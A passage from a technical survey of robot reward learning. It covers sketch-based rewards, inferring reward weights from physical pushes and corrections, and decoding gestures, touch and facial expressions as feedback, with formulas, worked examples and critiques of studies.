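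The agent learned about equally well with λ set to 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1, but much worse at 0.5, probably because the sketch-based reward began to outweigh the reward for completing the task. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 on a single step adds 0.59λ to the reward. At λ = 0.5, four such steps add more than completing the task does, whereas at λ = 0.005 it would take about 340 steps to add that much. Since the sketch-based demonstrations often fail, an agent that resembles them too closely will fail as well.

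In a simulated assembly task, the discriminator mainly sped up learning. The full method reached 93% success. Without the discriminator, the agent succeeded 20% of the time early in training but reached 98% when the researchers extended training to 100,000 steps, so the imitation policy and the task reward were eventually enough to learn the skill.

*Sketch-to-Skill* mainly compares its method with a similar one that starts from teleoperated demonstrations, in which someone steers the robot by remote control. On six other simulated tasks, each method had three examples per task, either pairs of sketches or demonstrations. *Sketch-to-Skill* reports overall performance at about 96% of the teleoperated method's and about 170% above that of reinforcement learning with no examples. On the assembly task, the teleoperated method succeeded almost every time.

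The team also taught three tasks to a real arm:

- **Pressing a button.** Imitation alone reached 80%, and so did reinforcement learning, which ran without the discriminator.
- **Pressing a toaster's lever.** Success rose from 60% with imitation to about 90% within 10,000 interactions.
- **Moving bread from the toaster to a plate.** Success rose from 36% to about 80% within 30,000 interactions.

These figures measure the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the discriminator contributed. The sketch made practice more efficient, but a person still defined the goal by judging whether each attempt had succeeded and giving a reward of 1 if it had.

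### What a flat drawing leaves out

A point on a photograph could stand for any position along the line of sight from the camera. *L2D2* measures how much information disappears in this way:

I_loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z))

The variances measure how widely the robot's hand can move along each axis, with z pointing away from the camera and x and y running across the image. If the hand's positions have standard deviations of 30, 20 and 10 centimetres along three perpendicular directions, the variances are 900, 400 and 100. A camera that looks along the 10-centimetre direction loses 100/1,400, or 7%, of the total variance, while one that looks along the 30-centimetre direction loses 64%. The best viewing direction is the one along which the hand's position varies least, and it can be found with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

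This formula gives equal weight to every movement in the workspace, which may not suit the task. If a robot's hand ranges widely over a desk but only a little in height, the camera with the lowest average loss points straight down. From there, an arc that carries a cup over a laptop looks like a straight line through the laptop. A designer who expects such arcs may do better with a camera at the side, even though its average loss is higher.

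A flat drawing lacks depth information whatever the viewpoint, so the system must get it another way. *L2D2* trains a neural network to turn each pixel into a position in space, using pairs of pixels and positions that the system generates automatically. The network minimises squared error, so where many positions share a pixel, its output will tend towards their average. Other systems need more input from the user. *Sketch-to-Skill* requires a second drawing from another angle, and RT-Trajectory, an earlier system, requires users to state the height at key points. When 12 beginners tried all three approaches, their paired drawings often failed to line up, and they were unsure which heights to enter.

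A line also lacks timing and force. *Sketch-to-Skill* can shade the line from green to red to show the order of the movement, though not its speed. The shading helps where a path crosses itself, and on the assembly task it cut the error in the reconstructed paths by about a third. The tablet interface in *L2D2* adds sliders for turning the gripper and buttons for opening and closing it, but it has no control for how hard the robot should press.

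A drawing on a photograph also doesn't show how objects react to the robot. A robot trained only on drawings may miss a cube and carry on to the basket with an empty gripper, because no drawing showed what a failed grasp looks like. The researchers partly fill this gap by assuming that whenever the gripper closes, a nearby object moves with it.

The system also collects a few demonstrations or corrections on the real robot and uses them twice. First, the recorded positions improve the network that converts pixels into positions in space, and the system uses the improved network to reconstruct all the earlier drawings. The policy then trains on the reconstructed drawings and afterward on the physical examples alone, because in a mixed set the many drawings would outweigh the few physical examples.

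To teach the robot to lift a cube and push a bowl, expert users gave it 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations per task. The robot did about as well as with 60 teleoperated demonstrations, and significantly better than with drawings alone. The 12 beginners each gave four drawings and one physical demonstration per task, and again the result did not differ significantly from teleoperation. With only ten test arrangements per task, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. There is clearer evidence that *L2D2* saves effort. It needed less than 75% of the time people spent on physical demonstrations, partly because its software moves objects around in the photograph, so users don't have to rearrange the table. Eight of the 12 beginners preferred drawing to teleoperation.

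All of this refines imitation and involves no reward. *L2D2* also outperformed the two-view drawings of *Sketch-to-Skill*, but the comparison used only imitation to train the policies, so it left out the trial and error that had made up for poor demonstrations in the original *Sketch-to-Skill* method.

### Drawings that never become a reward

Two earlier systems treat a drawing as a command. RT-Trajectory (2023) gives the policy a rough sketch of the path as an extra input, and RT-Sketch (2024) gives it a drawing of how the scene should look at the end. *Sketch-to-Skill* describes both as imitation learning. Each policy learns from demonstrations how to follow a drawing, without a reward. A new drawing can change what the robot does without further training, but the robot can't improve through practice because it has no measure of whether an attempt went well.

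More recent systems use large pretrained models to interpret the drawing. In *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (Barron, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a person draws arrows and writes notes such as "repeat 3x" on a picture of one scene, and the robot carries out the task in another. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that accepts images, works out the intended task and names the important points in the new scene. A smaller model, Molmo, locates those points in the image. o3 then draws a path on two views of the scene, and a program finds where the lines of sight from the two cameras meet in space.

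With one annotated picture per task, the robot succeeded in at least 90% of tests on six of eight simulated tasks. Its success rate was 55% for pulling out a Jenga block and 25% for fitting a square block onto a peg. Without Molmo's coordinates, o3's success rate never exceeded 45% and was zero on four tasks. Locating things precisely was evidently harder than interpreting the drawing.

So far no reward is involved, but Barron and colleagues add an optional stage of reinforcement learning, which minimises

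λ E‖π(s) − a‖² − (1 − λ) E[Q(s, π(s))]

The first term penalises the policy π for choosing actions that differ from those on the generated paths. The second favours actions with a high expected total reward, which comes from the simulator and for Jenga was success or failure. The drawing therefore influences learning without being part of the reward. In *Sketch-to-Skill*, by contrast, resemblance to the sketch is part of the reward that the agent adds up, so an action can earn credit for leading to sketch-like movements later. With the extra stage, success at Jenga rose to around 90%, while agents that started from scratch never succeeded.

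*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household chores such as mopping round a table. The user draws on a photograph and may add a few words. Pretrained models process the photograph and the words. The program splits the stroke wherever it turns by more than 30° or runs for more than half a metre. A neural network then assigns each piece one of seven commands, such as "forward", a turn or "cover area".

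The network learns from examples with known answers. One part of its training error measures the distance between the path its commands would produce and the path the user drew, matched point by point regardless of speed. The negative of that distance could serve as a reward, but the robot never uses it to learn by trial and error. Human evaluators judged whether the robot had completed each task, but their verdicts didn't affect training either.

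The system completed 75% of tasks when the sketch had at most two corners and 47% when it had six or more. With only the photograph and words, overall completion fell from 61% to 32%, so the sketch supplied much of the instruction. In a study with 32 people and real robots, completion ranged from 86% among participants with little technical experience to 96% in the control group. These rates may be so much higher because the study's two chores were short.

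General-purpose robot models still follow visual marks much less reliably than words. In *LIBERO-VIFO*, Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They used software to add arrows, paths, signs and other cues to the images, and gave the robot no instruction except to follow the cue. The models completed 0% to 61% of the tasks, compared with 96% to 99% when words described the task. By type of cue, the best result was 78% for text written into the image and 53% for geometric cues, the category closest to a drawn path.

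A model that could explain a cue did not always act on it. One model answered every question about a cue correctly in 17% of cases and completed 34% of the tasks, while another answered every question correctly in only 2% of cases but completed 61% of the tasks. A third completed no tasks when told to follow the cue but 60% when given no instruction, so some of its successes may have come from recognising a familiar scene.

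## What does pushing or guiding a robot by hand reveal about the reward?

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves like a damped spring. It gives way while someone pushes and returns to its planned path when they let go, so a person who wants the arm to carry a full cup around a laptop has to hold it aside until the cup has passed. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing the task wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward.

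Most of the systems below learn a reward, or part of one, from how a person pushes or guides the robot. A planner then computes the path with the highest total reward, rather than the robot finding it by trial and error, which would be slow and possibly dangerous with someone's hand on the arm.

### A push as a noisy choice

Treating a push as evidence requires a model of how people choose what to do. The usual one, the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model, assumes that a person is more likely to choose an input the higher the reward of the behaviour it produces. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

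P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The person chooses the input c from a set of options C. A reward function r can score a path but not a push or a sentence, so the grounding function ψ turns each input into the robot behaviour it stands for. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β ≥ 0 describes how reliably the person picks the better option.

With two motions to choose from and β = 1, this is the preference formula from the cup example, which gave the better motion a probability of 0.73. That probability rises to 0.99 at β = 5 and falls to 0.5, a random choice, at β = 0.

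The robot uses the formula and Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the person's choice, c. It starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have in mind. It multiplies each by the probability that someone with that reward would have chosen c, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback fit this one formula and differ only in C and ψ:

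| Input | Options the person chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions shown | The chosen motion |
| Demonstration | Every possible path | The demonstrated path |
| Push | Every change of position the person could have made | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Improved path | The robot's path and the improved one | The chosen path |
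| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | The path so far, followed by standing still, or the full planned path |
| Instruction in words | Every possible instruction | Any path that fits the words |

They fit praise and punishment into the same scheme, and even the state in which someone has left a room.

The robot can be sure what the options were only in a comparison. For a push, the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. Suppose a trainer pushes a cup 5 centimetres closer to the table, and the robot is considering two possible rewards. Under the first, lower is better, and pushes of 0, 5 and 10 centimetres are worth 0, 1 and 2. Under the second, height doesn't matter, and all three pushes are worth 0.

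If the trainer could only push the cup down 5 centimetres or do nothing, the first reward, which favours a lower cup, gives the push a probability of 0.73. The second, which does not depend on height, gives it 0.5, so the push is evidence that lower is better. If the trainer could also have pushed 10 centimetres, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.33. The same push is then evidence against the first reward, because someone who wanted the cup low would probably have pushed further. But the trainer may have stopped at 5 centimetres to save effort, which is one reason Bajcsy and colleagues include an effort penalty in their model.

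### From a push to new reward weights

Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has already listed. Over a whole path ξ, the total reward is

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) contains the path's total for each feature and θ contains the weights. The person knows θ and the robot has to estimate it.

When someone pushes the arm, a program estimates the whole path they intended, ξ_h, from the planned path, ξ_r, and the force of the push. With β fixed at 1, the noisy-rational model makes the probability of ξ_h proportional to

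exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The second term is the penalty for effort, and λ sets its size. An exact probability would require dividing by a total over every path the person could have intended, which would take far too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total by expanding around the planned path, the best one under the robot's current weights. The result is

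P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

They also assume that the true weights probably lie near the current estimate, θ̂, and use a bell-shaped prior with variance α. After taking logarithms, they can ignore the effort term because it doesn't contain θ. The most probable weights are then those that maximise

θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) = (θ − θ̂)/α, and so the update is

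θ̂ ← θ̂ + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

The weight of a feature rises if the intended path contains more of it than the planned path, and falls if it contains less. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task. Each further push adds another difference in features. This treats the pushes as independent, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops.

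Suppose the robot rewards nearness to the table but ignores the laptop. A trainer pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally lifts it a little. With α = 0.2, the update looks like this:

| | Nearness to table | Nearness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Total along the planned path | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Total along the intended path | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Old weights | 0.5 | 0 |
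| New weights | 0.42 | −0.5 |

Under the old weights, the planned path had a reward of 3.0 and the path the trainer wanted had a reward of 2.8. Under the new weights, these rewards are 0.52 and 1.60, so the robot now prefers the path the trainer wanted. It will also keep away from a second laptop further along, whereas a robot that had only bent its path would not.

The accidental lift also changed the reward, lowering the table's weight from 0.5 to 0.42. To avoid this, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example, the laptop's weight would still drop to −0.5, but the table's would stay at 0.5.

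In one simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In separate tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path. Compared with impedance control, learning from pushes meant that people used less force, spent less time pushing and got the arm closer to that path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the robot using impedance control. They found the two about equally predictable.

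The reward in each task had only two features, the speed of the motion and the feature that needed correcting, so the robot had one weight to learn. The study therefore shows that people benefit when a robot adapts to a push, but it hardly tests whether the robot can tell which aspect of the motion the person objected to.

Losey and colleagues' second study, with 12 people, was a harder test. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced a final reward closer to the intended one than updating all the weights together. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot was better at keeping the angle right but learned the height less accurately. The time and force people used didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Participants knew which rule the robot was following, so they could adjust their pushes to it.

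### Extending one push to a whole path

The update needs an intended path, but a push directly moves the arm at only one point on its path. If the program changed only that point, the path would jump aside and back, which is rarely what anyone wants, and the feature totals would change very little.

Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, look for the path that passes through the corrected point, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original. Which path that is depends on how the difference between two paths is measured. The ordinary, Euclidean measure adds up the squared distances between matching points, so the smallest change moves only the corrected point. A measure based on velocity penalises sudden differences between neighbouring points, so the change spreads along the path.

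If someone moves the middle point of an 11-point path by 10 centimetres, the other ten points stay put under the Euclidean measure, while under the velocity measure the points shift by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 centimetres. The total shift is five times as large with the velocity measure, so the same correction can change the weights much more. This fits Zhang and Dragan's finding that spreading corrections widely worked best with a smaller step size.

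In simulations, spreading a correction widely along the robot's path worked better than spreading it narrowly when the scene was simple, but worse when it was cluttered. A shift that moves the arm away from a laptop may also move it past a vase ten points later along the path, and the robot will then learn something about vases that the person didn't mean to teach it.

Twenty-six students then taught a real arm to carry a cup low over a table and away from a laptop. With each measure, they could choose up to five points on the path and correct them by moving the arm by hand. The velocity measure led to paths closer to the researchers' objective, clearly in one of the two scenes and marginally in the other. Participants also said the extended paths better matched what they had in mind.

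Half of the comparison was about where to correct the robot's path. People who chose the point themselves taught the robot better than people told to correct it where its path was furthest from the desired one, although they rated their corrections as less effective. This is encouraging for free-form input because people seem to sense where a push will help. But every participant had already seen the ideal path, unlike someone using a new robot at home.

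### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

All these updates fail if the person cares about something that is missing from the list of features. If a robot has no feature for the laptop, a push away from the laptop will change the weight of whatever other features the push affected, such as the cup's height.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot check for this by estimating β from the push instead of fixing it. The estimate is low if the available features can't make the push look like a sensible choice. If it falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

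The person does so with feature traces. To teach nearness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. The feature should be strong at the start of each trace, weak at the end, and should only decrease in between. A neural network φ learns it from the order of the states, using a formula like the one for preferences:

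P(s has the higher value than s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

A single trace contains many such pairs: traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 states, which form 741 ordered pairs. FERL also links separate recordings, which Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss for sketched curves does not do. It trains the network to give all the starting states similar values, and likewise all the end states.

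A trace doesn't show whether the feature is good or bad, so the robot adds the new feature to the reward with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to set the weight. The method's main attraction is that the robot uses the traces to learn what nearness to a laptop means and the push to learn how much it matters.

An expert who knew the algorithm taught a real robot arm six features, including the cup's angle, distance from the table and a personal space that extends further in front of someone than to the side. The researchers checked the learned features at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. The errors were well below an untrained network's and mostly shrank with more traces. However, the network learned poorly when given positions and orientations together, because it picked up accidental connections between them. The researchers gave it only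 one or the other, so someone had to know which of the two the feature depended on.

They then compared FERL's complete rewards with those of a neural network on three tasks, each with one feature missing. The network learned from full demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. With up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored higher on the true reward across 100 pairs of start and goal positions.

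Twelve non-experts, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out in-person tests. They gave ten traces for each feature. Their errors were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with so few people, that doesn't show they were equally good. Rewards built on their features still beat those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

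That last comparison slightly overstates how well the participants did, because an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights and the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away at home must first work out what bothered them, and if the answer is "comfort", it isn't obvious where a trace should start.

### Learning without a list of features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use a neural network to score each state directly, without named features. A path's reward is the sum of its states' scores. A program adds small, smooth random bends to copies of whatever path the person provided, then uses the preference formula from the cup example to train the network to score the original higher.

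A person can demonstrate the whole task by guiding the robot arm through it, correct part of a motion, or rank several motions. A demonstration should receive a higher reward than altered copies of it. A correction should receive a higher reward than both its own altered copies and the stretch of motion it replaced. Rankings need no altered copies because they already compare motions.

In terms of the noisy-rational model, Mehta and Losey use a very small set of options, all close to the trainer's correction. Bajcsy and colleagues only needed a correction to be better than the robot's plan, but here it should also be better than nearly all the options around it. If someone in a hurry moves the cup 10 centimetres when they wanted 15, some of the altered copies will be better than the correction, but training will still score them lower.

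Fifteen people tested the method on a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, staying away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Everyone taught the robot with four methods, giving six inputs for each. For the new method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Two of the other methods used six demonstrations, and the third used two demonstrations and four rankings.

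The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot's final path earned than the best path. On the task of staying away from the user, the new method had significantly lower regret than all three rivals. On the other two tasks, it significantly beat two of them but not behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions without learning a reward. Participants rated the new method the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to teach. They also preferred it to the two slower methods, but impatience may explain some of that preference, because those methods took over 15 minutes, compared with about 10.

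Because the methods received different kinds of input, the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the training rule and how much from mixing demonstrations, corrections and rankings. The simulations suggest the mixture matters a great deal. With all three kinds of input, the method outperformed the competing methods that learned without features, but with only one or two kinds it sometimes did no better.

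Mehta and Losey also compared their method with FERL, using ten simulated people and 20 inputs on each of three tasks. When the robot knew all the relevant features, FERL did better on two tasks and about equally well on the third. When one or more features were missing, the new method had lower regret throughout, even though FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature. The simulated people's corrections were optimal for the true reward, which suits the new method because it assumes that nearby alternatives are worse than the correction. A named feature may still be safer when the trainer is hasty, as in the cup example.

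### The moment someone steps in

The methods so far learn from what a person changes, but when the person intervenes is also informative. If someone lets the arm move for eight seconds and then grabs it, something about the last second probably bothered them.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested the noisy-rational model on 3,585 corrections by 120 people. The participants watched a robot arm put shapes into holes and could correct it at any time. They believed the arm was learning from their corrections, but it followed prepared paths.

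Two versions of a neural network predicted when people would step in. The first received only the efficiency of the motion, the quantity that a common form of the noisy-rational model uses. The second received six more measurements, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the goal and how clearly its motion showed where it was going. The second version predicted interventions better, particularly late in the motion. Removing efficiency from its inputs made the later predictions worse, so people do seem to react to inefficient motion, along with other things.

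This result is stronger evidence against a narrow reward than against the exponential formula. Wang and colleagues measured efficiency by path length, and a noisy-rational model whose reward also included clear, direct motion might have fit the data much better.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) later turned timing into comparisons in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. Using 876 corrections from the same data, they trained networks to estimate how good the person thought the situation was at each moment. One network learned to rate each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path it replaced. Another learned to rate the situation as steadily worse in the run-up to the intervention.

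The network trained on corrected paths identified the goal more accurately, while the one trained on the run-up predicted more accurately how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the other network. Together, the two did about as well on each task as the better network alone, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

In the first job, how the two paths are compared also matters when learning from pushes. When a network compared only the paths' averages, the error in its estimate of the goal was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Comparing the paths point by point reduced the error to 0.07. Averages don't show where along the path the improvement happened, and neither do the totals in Bajcsy and colleagues' update. However, the network's training also used the true goals, and nobody has yet used its estimates to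 control a robot.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person who drags the arm away from a laptop may also drag it away from a cup beside the laptop, and the robot can't tell from the drag which object mattered. Updating only one reward weight per correction helps only if the feature the person meant to correct changed most. In October 2026, Ngui, McBeth and Amato proposed letting people change the scene instead, in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual version of the scene until the motion is acceptable. If moving the laptop away makes the motion acceptable, the robot's speed, posture and path can't explain the difference, because none of them changed.

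The FERRET system extends FERL's feature traces. A trace can now be a series of laptop positions while the arm's path stays fixed. People can also change an object's properties, for instance by replacing an empty cup with a full one, which they could not express by pushing the arm.

Ngui and colleagues tried two kinds of neural network. Their relational model receives the robot hand's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties. Moving the laptop left changes this relative position in much the same way as moving the hand right, so the model can learn from both kinds of trace. Their graph models connect objects to one another as well as to the hand, and must learn which connections matter.

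When the laptop stood alone, every model eventually learned to avoid it from traces of the moving arm. When a cup stood next to it, none of them learned from those traces that the laptop was the object to avoid, and they marked the whole area around both objects as bad. When the traces moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one, but the graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL's original network did not connect the feature with the laptop.

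In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph models did best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. But this test used traces of the moving arm with different cups, so it is stronger evidence for giving the network information about objects than for editing the scene.

Scene edits may not remove all the ambiguity either. Moving a laptop away from the robot's path can also move it away from a cup or towards the edge of the table, and a person might care about those distances too. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested how other people would choose between moving the arm and moving the objects. So far, FERRET learns only the feature, not its weight. To find the weight, the researchers suggest asking people to stop editing as soon as the motion becomes acceptable, which would show how much extra movement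 the robot should accept to keep its distance.

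## How are gestures, touches and facial expressions read as praise or criticism?

Pushing a robot's arm shows it the path the person wanted, but a frown or a pat on the head doesn't, so a program has to learn from examples what these reactions mean. The examples usually come from calibration, in which the agent acts in a setting where the designers already know which actions are right, and makes some mistakes on purpose. A camera, microphone or touch sensor records the person's reactions, and the program labels each one according to whether the action was right. It then uses the labelled reactions to train a reward decoder, which can score reactions to actions that nobody has labelled.

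Suppose a robot carries a cup past a laptop 20 times, ten times safely and ten times badly. The trainer raises a hand after eight of the bad runs and two of the safe ones, so during calibration a raised hand indicates a bad run with probability 0.8. Later the robot improves, and only one run in ten is bad. If the trainer's habits stay the same, then

P(bad | raised hand) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

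More than two thirds of the raised hands now follow safe runs, so a decoder that still outputs 0.8 will penalise good behaviour. Calibration also depends on the person agreeing with the known answers and reacting the same way once the real task begins.

### Games that provoke praise and criticism

An early system that went through the whole procedure used AIBO, a robot dog. In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, Austermann and Yamada (2009) had ten people teach it simple games. In Pairs, the robot turned over two cards, and anyone could see whether they matched. The program therefore predicted praise after a match and criticism after a mismatch, and it could prompt either one by choosing its move.

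The cards were images on a screen because AIBO handles objects clumsily. If it had dropped a real card without detecting it, the program might have stored the player's criticism as a reaction to a good move.

Participants felt understood during these games, although the robot did not understand anything they told it. In a picture-matching game, the program simply made more correct choices over time. Participants rated how well the robot understood their feedback at 1.27 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They rated it 1.81 in a dog-training task, where a human operator controlled the robot.

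Connect Four worked less well because people often couldn't tell whether a move was good. Their feedback became sparse and tentative, with remarks such as "good, isn't it?"

The decoder learns in two stages, and the first only groups similar reactions. For speech it uses hidden Markov models, which treat an utterance as a series of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing certain sounds and of leading to the next state. The decoder compares how well a new utterance fits its existing models with how well it fits an unrestricted string of speech sounds. If the unrestricted string fits clearly better, the decoder creates a new model. Otherwise it refines the best existing one. It groups tones of voice by pitch and loudness. The touch sensors register contact but not force, so the decoder sorts touches by whether they last less than half a second, up to a second, or longer.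 Short touches were typically hits and longer ones strokes, though many participants touched the robot only to praise it.

In the second stage, the program links each group to approval or disapproval. It uses the Rescorla–Wagner model, a formula from psychology for how animals learn that one event goes with another:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_all)

V is the strength of the link between one cue, such as a stroke on the head, and approval. V_all is the combined strength of the cues, λ is the maximum strength, here 1, and α and β set the speed of learning. Suppose αβ is 0.25 and a user's stroke already has a strength of 0.8. If the user now adds a new word of praise, the word gains only 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Without the stroke, it would have gained 0.25. The decoder relies most on the cues each person uses most consistently. When approval comes without a familiar cue, λ is 0 for that cue and its link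 weakens, so the effect of an occasional mistake fades.

Austermann and Yamada trained a separate decoder for each person and tested it on held-out parts of the recordings. The decoders distinguished approval from disapproval with an average accuracy of 95.97%, although another account of the AIBO games gives an average of 90.33%. Accuracy was 84% with words alone, 84% with tone of voice alone and 88% with touch alone. Each decoder outputs one of two classes, which a designer could turn into rewards of +1 and −1. The researchers considered the decoders reliable enough for reinforcement learning, but they ran them only on recordings, and no robot learned a task from the output.

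The study offers almost no evidence about gestures as praise. Of the 2,409 rewards participants gave, 78.37% were speech, 20.92% were touches and 0.71% (17) were gestures. Participants often gestured to tell the robot what to do rather than to reward it, so the researchers left gestures out of the decoder.

People also differed widely in how they gave praise. On average, a participant shared a favourite expression of praise with only one of the others. Criticism varied less, and eight of the ten had the same favourite word for it, the Japanese for "wrong". A decoder trained on one household might therefore recognise a stranger's criticism more easily than their praise. Participants gave an average of 3.43 rewards per action, usually a touch and several remarks. If a decoder added 1 for each, the size of the reward would depend on how talkative the trainer was.

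*Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction* (Austermann, 2010) extended the method to commands. In a virtual living room, the program might switch off the light and wait for the user to ask for it to be turned back on. The program distinguished eight commands with 16 possible parameters at 84.45% accuracy. This decoder outputs an instruction for the robot's next action, not a reward.

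### Using key presses to label faces

Trainers grow tired of giving explicit feedback. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, note that people give less of it as learning progresses and praise more than they punish. Facial expressions might supply the missing feedback, because a trainer who has stopped pressing keys may still smile or frown.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed the faces of 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as they trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors used TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. The researchers then trained a neural network on data from 498 of the visitors to predict from a visitor's face which of the two keys they were pressing.

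In this form of calibration, the trainer's own key presses are the labels. The designers don't need a task with known answers, and the labels reflect the trainer's opinion even when the trainer is wrong about the game. But the labels cover only the moments when someone pressed a key, so a decoder trained on them has no examples of how people look when they are watching without an opinion or thinking about something else.

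The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent. Those visitors exaggerated their expressions, which made their faces easier to decode. Faces were also easier to decode when trainers competed. Only the key presses actually trained the agent, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too difficult. In a later simulation, though, an agent learned from the predicted feedback alone. The decoder's output therefore takes the place of a TAMER key press, an immediate judgement that the agent doesn't add up over time. The decoder's accuracy depended partly on posed expressions, so it probably overstates how well a decoder would read people who aren't performing for it.

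### When the face or the thumb is not the reward

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) includes the user's face in the state that the agent observes, but the reward comes only from a button.

The task is based on artificial arms, which have several grips. A simulated hand selects a grip and moves towards an object. If the user dislikes the choice, they can press the button, which gives a reward of −5 and sends the hand back to the start. Every other step gives a reward of 0. Software locates 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the agent's state consists only of these points and a constant. The agent learns with Sarsa, which is related to Q-learning but uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best available one.

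Suppose α, the size of each adjustment, is 0.5 and all the values start at zero. The user frowns, the hand moves forward anyway, and the user presses the button. The value of "move forward" when the user is frowning drops to −2.5, and if the same thing happens again, it drops to −3.75. The value of moving forward when the user is smiling stays at 0. The agent therefore keeps switching grips until the user looks pleased, and then moves. It has learned that a penalty is likely when the user frowns, but the reward never depends on the frown.

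Because the agent doesn't observe the object or the grip, it never learns which grip suits which object. It can handle new objects, but it needs someone there to react, which an agent with a reward model doesn't.

In the hardest test, each of the 15 episodes had a new object and the hand had five grips. The user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times across the 15 episodes with face valuing and 623.6 times without it, or about 9 and 42 times per episode. The agent without face valuing identified each object by a code number, which was useless because no object appeared twice. That agent did better when there were only two grips and a few recurring objects. One well-trained user did all the tests without knowing which agent was running. The researchers had asked this user to be as expressive as possible, so the results don't apply to ordinary facial expressions.

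*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) uses hand gestures instead of facial expressions. A motion sensor measures the roll of the user's right hand, which is its rotation about the line of the forearm. If the angle falls within a set range, the program sets a variable to 1 for thumbs up, and otherwise to −1 for thumbs down. The paper gives the range as above −45° and below −135°, which is impossible, so the intended range is presumably −135° to −45°. The rule has no neutral value, so a hand in any other position counts as disapproval.

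As in face valuing, the gesture enters the state, and the negative reward comes from a key, here the space bar. Alonso compared three agents on a simulated arm with four grips and two sizes of object:

| Agent | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Grip size and object size |
| With gestures | Grip size and thumb variable |
| Without gestures | Grip size only |

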